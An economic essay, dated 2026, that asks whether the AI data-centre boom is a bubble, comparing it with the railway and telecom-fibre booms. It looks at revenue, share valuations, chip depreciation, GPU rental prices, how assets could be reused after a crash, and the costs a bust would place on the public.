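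AI companies' revenue has grown quickly so far. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. He counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) at OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The AI companies' revenue comes from actual sales, whereas telecom investors relied on a false claim about traffic. The hyperscalers' capex for 2026 is still about eight times that revenue, although the buildings and equipment will be used for several years and will serve other customers too.

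Falling costs make future revenue hard to predict. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If prices fell equally fast, customers would have to buy about 13 times as much of the same work each year to keep their spending level, and about 21 times as much to increase it by 64 per cent. That is an extreme case, because many customers move to better and more expensive models.

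Van Nieuwerburgh expects cheaper computing to bring in enough new uses to keep data centres busy, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. A data-centre developer told him that the queue of possible uses was 12 miles long, though developers have an obvious interest in believing this. His interviewer, Aaron Klein of Brookings, gave a better example from banking. When a bank let customers check their balances online, each enquiry cost less than a phone call, but customers checked so much more often that the bank's total cost rose.

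Better optics contributed to the fibre glut by letting carriers handle growing traffic on the strands they were already using. More efficient AI models can likewise get more work out of chips that are already running. So far AI revenue has risen even as costs have plunged, which suggests that demand has grown faster than costs have fallen. The risk is that customers decide older, cheaper models are good enough, as Krugman thought some were beginning to do in the summer.

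### Share prices

AI companies make up an unusually large part of the American stock market. Deutsche Bank estimates that they accounted for about 37 per cent of the value of the 100 largest US companies in 2025 and account for about 30 per cent now. Among the 19 technological revolutions it studied, spanning two centuries, only the railways had a larger share.

This comparison probably exaggerates AI's weight. Unlike the railway companies, Microsoft and Amazon have other businesses, such as office software and groceries. A separate Bank of America comparison with the railways, described in *Chart des Tages* (2026), has the same problem. Its "AI Big 10" includes all of the Magnificent Seven technology companies, among them Tesla and Apple, which gets most of its value from phones. A large share of the stock market is also poor evidence of a bubble, since an important and profitable industry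 should be worth a lot.

Prices relative to profits are a more useful comparison, and by that measure AI looks much better than the dot-coms. EconoTimes' *Deutsche Bank Sees S&P 500 at 9,000 by 2027* (2026) reports that the bank expects S&P 500 companies to earn $430 a share in 2027, up 19 per cent on 2026. The index closed at 6,910 on 20 November, or about 16 times those earnings. The Nasdaq traded at around 200 times earnings in 2000. The gap is very large, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable, because one uses a forecast for a broad index and the other uses actual profits in a more speculative market.

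The obvious weakness is the forecast, which would be too high if profits turned out to be the earnings bubble that Oppenheimer worried about. Deutsche Bank's share strategists expect the index to reach 9,000, but its credit team recommends holding less debt than usual from chipmakers, new cloud companies and data centres.

Some AI shares have already crashed. Nvidia fell 14 per cent on 20 November, after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting, and was more than 40 per cent below its 6 October peak, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Regulators examine many companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong, so the inquiry is not evidence of another WorldCom.

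The sell-off had both triggers Dalio had named. Investors were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December, and Anthropic had just sold $81.3 billion of shares in what 虎嗅网 calls the largest public offering in history. But Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, more than six weeks after Nvidia's began to fall. The new supply therefore cannot have started the decline on its own, though investors may have sold in anticipation of it.

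### How much a few precedents can prove

Deutsche Bank also tried to estimate when AI shares would stop outperforming the market. According to 中财网's *200年股市研究警示* (2026), the bank studied seven comparable revolutions in information technology and found that shares typically peaked relative to the market about 5.4 years after the technology became a commercial product. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that pattern would put the peak in spring 2028.

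Seven cases are too few to support so exact a date. Even if they were independent draws from a large number of possible technology booms, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true median would have to run from the earliest peak in the sample to the latest. The cases are not independent, because the dot-com and telecom booms happened at the same time, with the same interest rates and many of the same investors. Moving the starting point from ChatGPT to an earlier or later product would also shift the date.

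William Gildea, who works with Exponential View, looked at nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 booms that needed a physical build-out, from British bicycle factories in the 1890s to American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four ended in a bust, and share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. He and Nathan Warren think AI shares two features with the busts. Investors can invest in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction.

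With 200 independent cases, chance alone would move the bust rate by only about six percentage points either way, but how the cases are selected could move it much further. Historians write much more about manias that ruined people than about industries that built steadily and made money, so a list of booms is likely to contain too many disasters. Defining a boom by a steep rise in share prices can have the same effect, because it favours industries whose shares had a long way to fall.

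虎嗅网 compares today's boom with earlier ones within AI, such as computer vision and self-driving cars, and reaches a milder conclusion. Funding for computer vision fell by 67 per cent, and for business automation software by 86 per cent in two years, but total private investment in AI never halved for long because investors moved on to the next idea. But those earlier waves relied mostly on venture capital and much less on debt. They also required far less construction than today's boom, so Gildea's build-outs are probably the better guide to what could happen to the data centres.

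## Whether useful infrastructure outlasts a crash

Jeff Bezos, who built Amazon during the dot-com bubble, called the AI boom "a kind of industrial bubble, as opposed to financial bubbles" at a conference in Turin on 3 October 2025. He said that investors fund almost everything at such times because they struggle to tell good ideas from bad ones (Paoli, 2025, *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*). His examples included the fibre-optic cable of the 1990s, which outlasted many of the companies that laid it, and that decade's biotech boom. The biotech investors "all lost money" (The Hill), but society got several life-saving drugs. He contrasted these with the banking crisis of 2008, which he called "just bad" (Female Invest, *Jeff Bezos hails AI boom as ‘good’ kind of bubble*).

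The Cambridge economist William Janeway argues that such a bubble could be "productive" (*In Search Of The AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals*, November 2025). In his account, nobody can know the returns on a transformational technology in advance, but speculators pay for the network anyway, years before trial and error reveals its best uses. The builders go bust and new owners take over. Janeway points out that nobody tore up the railway tracks or dug up the fibre afterwards.

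Janeway is less hopeful than Bezos about AI. He thinks many data centres could end up stranded, and that an early crash might help by stopping companies from building them. He also separates the question of whether the assets can raise productivity from the question of whether speculators bought them with borrowed money, which Bezos treats as one. A boom that builds productive assets with borrowed money is both industrial and financial, as the American railway boom that ended in 1873 was.

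Bezos is right about AI only if the assets last, new owners put them to use, and the public gains more than the construction cost. The boom must also have produced something the country would not have got anyway.

### How long the assets last

Railway track and fibre-optic cable can last for decades, but most of the money in an AI data centre goes on chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs $8.2 billion, of which the building and power make up $2.6 billion, or 32 per cent.

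| Part of the campus | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 68% |
| Building | $2.2 billion | 27% |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | 5% |

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects space and power to last 15 to 20 years. *The Benefits of Bubbles*, an essay in the technology newsletter Stratechery, quotes her and concludes that the AI bubble could disappoint to the extent that the money is spent on chips.

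The telecom boom's assets may have been less durable than people remember. Long-haul fibre accounted for at most about a fifth of the spending, and some of the rest went on switches and other electronics that soon became outdated.

Much of the argument about chips is about accounting. A company that pays $40,000 for a chip and spreads the cost evenly over six years records $6,667 of depreciation a year. If it spread the cost over three years, it would record $13,333 a year and report lower profits. Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, accuses the big technology companies of choosing lifespans that are too long. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) reported that, on his figures, this would inflate profits by 26.9 per cent at Oracle and 20.8 per cent at Meta. Oracle declined to comment and Meta did not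 respond.

Other companies have answered him. In August 2026 Nvidia's finance chief said its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

The physical evidence supports the companies. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a research cluster whose operators replaced fewer than 1 per cent of its Nvidia chips a year. Google and Microsoft have been retiring working chips from their clouds seven to nine years after launch.

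Rents have been less steady. Nvidia's H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in summer 2023, but by October 2025 a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour. Demand then exceeded supply, and the contract price rose to $2.35 by March 2026. The older A100 rented for $4.10 an hour when Amazon introduced it in 2020 and now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli puts the cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, so owners still make money. In August CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029.

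These rents are poor evidence of what would happen in a crash, because they come from a shortage. The accounting analyst Shivaram Rajgopal similarly warns in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. A fall of 61 to 75 per cent would reduce the A100's rent to its running cost. The H100's price fell by more than that in about two years while AI was booming, although part of the drop comes from comparing an hourly price with a cheaper long-term one.

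Even then, owners might not switch the chips off. Of the A100's hourly running cost, about $0.36 is for space in a data centre and only about $0.05 is for electricity. An owner with no other use for the space would save little more than the electricity by shutting the chip down. A crash could therefore leave several years of very cheap computing, which would benefit users but mean heavy losses for whoever had bought the chips.

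Burry could also be right that current profits look too good even if he is wrong about how long chips last. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023 would bring in about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two. Companies charge the same depreciation every year, so chips look most profitable when they are new, and a company that is buying chips quickly owns mostly new ones. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 31 per cent of the cash from a fleet growing by 50 per cent a year, and 40 per cent once growth stops. This is a reason to worry about share prices, but it does not make the chips less useful.

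Whether six to nine years is long enough depends on how soon people find good uses for AI. Janeway gives two precedents in which this took longer than any chip would last. Construction of the first American railway began in 1828, but mail-order retail, which he considers the railways' "killer app", began only in 1872. Amazon was founded 22 years after engineers demonstrated a forerunner of the internet in 1972.

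But Janeway counts from the start of each technology rather than from the investment boom. Mail order began during the American railway boom of 1866 to 1873, and Amazon was already selling books when telecom companies were laying most of their fibre. AI data centres already have paying customers, so their chips do not have to last for decades until demand appears, though they will still need customers soon after any crash.

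### Putting the assets back to work

Dark fibre became useful partly because its new owners had not paid to lay it. In 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5 per cent of Global Crossing out of bankruptcy for $250 million. Level 3, which had also built far more fibre than it needed, bought the company in 2011. Owners who had bought fibre cheaply could charge low prices and still make a profit, and they only had to add equipment to light a dark strand. Stratechery argues that this almost free capacity allowed so much of the internet to be free to use.

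Carriers took many years to light the fibre, and most of it was still dark four years after the crash. Better optics had added to the glut and also prolonged it, because when an upgrade multiplies a strand's capacity by 320, traffic can double every year for more than eight years before the carrier needs another strand. Fibre could sit unused in the ground for that long and still be useful, but a chip left idle for eight years would be about as old as the ones Google and Microsoft have been throwing out.

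Ed Zitron is mostly right that idle AI chips would have few other uses. They can do scientific computing, and Zeoli notes that Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, ran 27,756 older Nvidia chips at over 80 per cent of capacity for five and a half years. But the single 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh describes would hold about 84,000 far more powerful chips, so science could absorb only a small part of a national glut.

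However, railway track and fibre also had only one use each, carrying trains and carrying signals. They proved useful after the crashes because lower prices increased demand for that same use. The same could happen with AI chips, since people who cannot afford much AI today might use a lot more of it at a quarter of the price. Owners already move older chips from training the most advanced models to lighter work, such as answering users' questions. Zitron's objection holds only if demand for AI stays weak even when computing is almost free.

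The data centre building would be harder to reuse than it looks. A rack of ordinary servers uses 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack uses about 142 and needs liquid cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that later chips could make today's data centres expensive to refit. Training does not need fast responses, so companies can put training campuses far from cities, but this makes the sites less suitable for services that do need them.

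If a new owner got the campus for free after its chips had become worthless, filling it with new ones would still cost $5.6 billion at today's prices. The free building and power would therefore save at most 32 per cent of the cost of a new campus, and less if the building needed work. By contrast, someone who got dark fibre for free avoided most of the digging, which was the hard part of laying it.

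Cheap resale is not certain either. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that operators rarely move a rack once it is installed, and that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies bar them from selling their AI servers in the ordinary course of business. A failing company would therefore be more likely to cut its hourly rental prices, or lose the whole site to its lenders, than to sell its chips. The chips' residual value, meaning what they are worth after their first owner or first use has failed, would depend on how much they could earn in hourly rent.

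Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that hyperscalers control much of the AI market and can use that position to keep gains that would otherwise go to application builders and users. Strong balance sheets make a financial disaster less likely, but they also put owners under less pressure to sell cheaply, so bargain computing could be less likely too. Competition may still force prices down, as it has for AI models so far.

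### Public gains and private losses

If investors spend $8.2 billion on a campus and later sell it for $2 billion, they lose $6.2 billion. The sale price only determines how much of the loss they bear and how much of the future income the buyer gets. Society gains from the investment if the computing is worth more to people than the labour, materials and electricity that went into the campus.

The usual reason to expect that they will is William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating companies kept only 3.7 per cent of the value of their ideas. Harford explains that small share with the "alchemist's fallacy". Anyone who learned to turn lead into gold would soon have imitators, and gold would become cheap.

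But the estimate covers only how companies and the public divide the value. If a data centre produces nothing that anybody wants, the public gains nothing, whatever its share. Nordhaus also averaged over new ideas, whereas a glut consists of extra copies of an old one. The first railway between two cities can transform travel between them, while the third mostly takes passengers from the other two. Britain already had this problem in the 1830s, when the *Edinburgh Review* complained that two, three or four rival lines were starting at once between the same places.

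Andrew Odlyzko has similar doubts about the railway mania of the 1860s, and told Harford that its social gains may not have outweighed investors' losses. By 1860 Britain probably had railways on most of the best routes. The network as a whole could have been enormously valuable even if the lines added in the 1860s were not worth building.

The economist Brad DeLong distinguishes pure waste from overbuilding that loses investors money but helps other people enough to justify its cost. He notes in *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots* (November 2025) that both look like waste to the investors. He expects AI's users to gain a great deal because competition will keep the models cheap.

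Surplus computing is useful to more people than surplus railway. A spare chip can do most kinds of AI work for people almost anywhere, while a third line between York and Leeds can't serve Cornwall. Overbuilding would therefore lower computing prices widely. But this benefit would shrink as the chips aged, whereas a badly placed railway might attract traffic later.

### What would have happened without a bubble

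Defenders of bubbles also claim that cautious investors build too little. Fortune (2021) argued that without "bubbly finance" the railways and fibre networks "would not have occurred in this way". That is probably true, but another way might have been better. William Quinn's comparison with Europe suggests this, since central planning let much of the continent avoid an inefficient network like Britain's. The comparison doesn't show how quickly planners would have built Britain's lines, and a delay would have had its own drawbacks.

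Parliament's approval of each British line was a poor substitute for planning. In an earlier essay, *Productive Bubbles*, Janeway says that the promoters' detailed forecasts came true only occasionally, and often by accident. Speculators have rarely had to develop other technologies without government help. Janeway describes how American electricity companies received local monopolies in exchange for limits on their prices, and how the Department of Defense paid for early research on semiconductors and bought the products.

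Stratechery bases its case against caution on *Boom*, in which Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber blame technological stagnation on a growing fear of risk. They think bubbles help by getting people to invest in related things at the same time. For example, internet providers made online shops a better idea, and the shops gave people a reason to pay for the internet. Stratechery cites virtual reality as a technology that had no bubble. Meta's division had recorded $83.2 billion of costs and $10.8 billion of revenue, and the essay suggests that a crowd of start-ups might have invented more. That may be right, but Meta's losses also show that a rich company will make an enormous speculative investment without a bubble.

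The hyperscalers were already spending heavily before ChatGPT, and would surely have built some AI data centres in calmer markets. A bubble therefore mainly speeds up construction and adds capacity. Building early is worth less for chips than for track, because a railway finished five years early gives people five more years of service, while a company that buys chips five years early misses the improvements made in between.

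### Knowledge and electricity

The most useful thing left after an AI crash might be knowledge rather than data centres. Knowledge does not wear out, and other people can often use it after the company that paid for it has gone. Stratechery gives the example of a 1999 invention by Microsoft, then competing with Netscape, that let part of a web page change without reloading the whole page. This helped turn the browser into a place where people could do real work. The biotech drugs Bezos cites are a similar case.

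AI models only partly fit this description. Copying a model costs almost nothing if its owner allows it, but running it takes chips, and better models soon replace it. Software, training methods and people's skills should keep their value for longer. They are probably the best argument in favour of an AI bubble, but they justify research better than construction, because engineers learn less each time they build the same campus again.

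New power supply could also outlast the boom, as it has before. Janeway notes that American generating capacity grew from 13 million to 33 million kilowatts by 1929, during a boom that ended in the Great Depression. Factories and homes could use that electricity whatever happened to share prices. According to Stratechery, a large increase in power generation would justify the AI bubble even if AI did nothing else.

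But power infrastructure, such as substations and grid connections, makes up only 5 per cent of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. New power stations would add to that. Their usefulness after a crash would depend on their location, since a remote plant needs transmission lines to reach other customers.

### Costs for people who did not invest

A bust would also hurt people who had not invested. In Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*, from July 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh says that the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". If construction stopped suddenly, electricians, builders and suppliers' employees would lose work, and they might not be the ones who later benefited from cheap computing.

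Local taxpayers could lose too. American states often exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and towns offer their own tax breaks. *When Is the Ledger Complete?*, a blog post on data-centre finance, points out that when a heavily indebted operator fails, lenders take over the property, while the town that gave up the tax has no claim on it.

The damage to everyone else would depend heavily on how much of the boom was financed by debt. Janeway thinks the dot-com bust did fairly modest economic harm because most of the speculation was in shares, and central banks could contain it with ordinary interest-rate cuts. In 2008, by contrast, the public had to support the banks. AI companies' growing reliance on borrowing makes the milder outcome less likely. Nordhaus's estimate leaves out the harm done when the money behind innovations disappears, so it can't be used to judge this damage.
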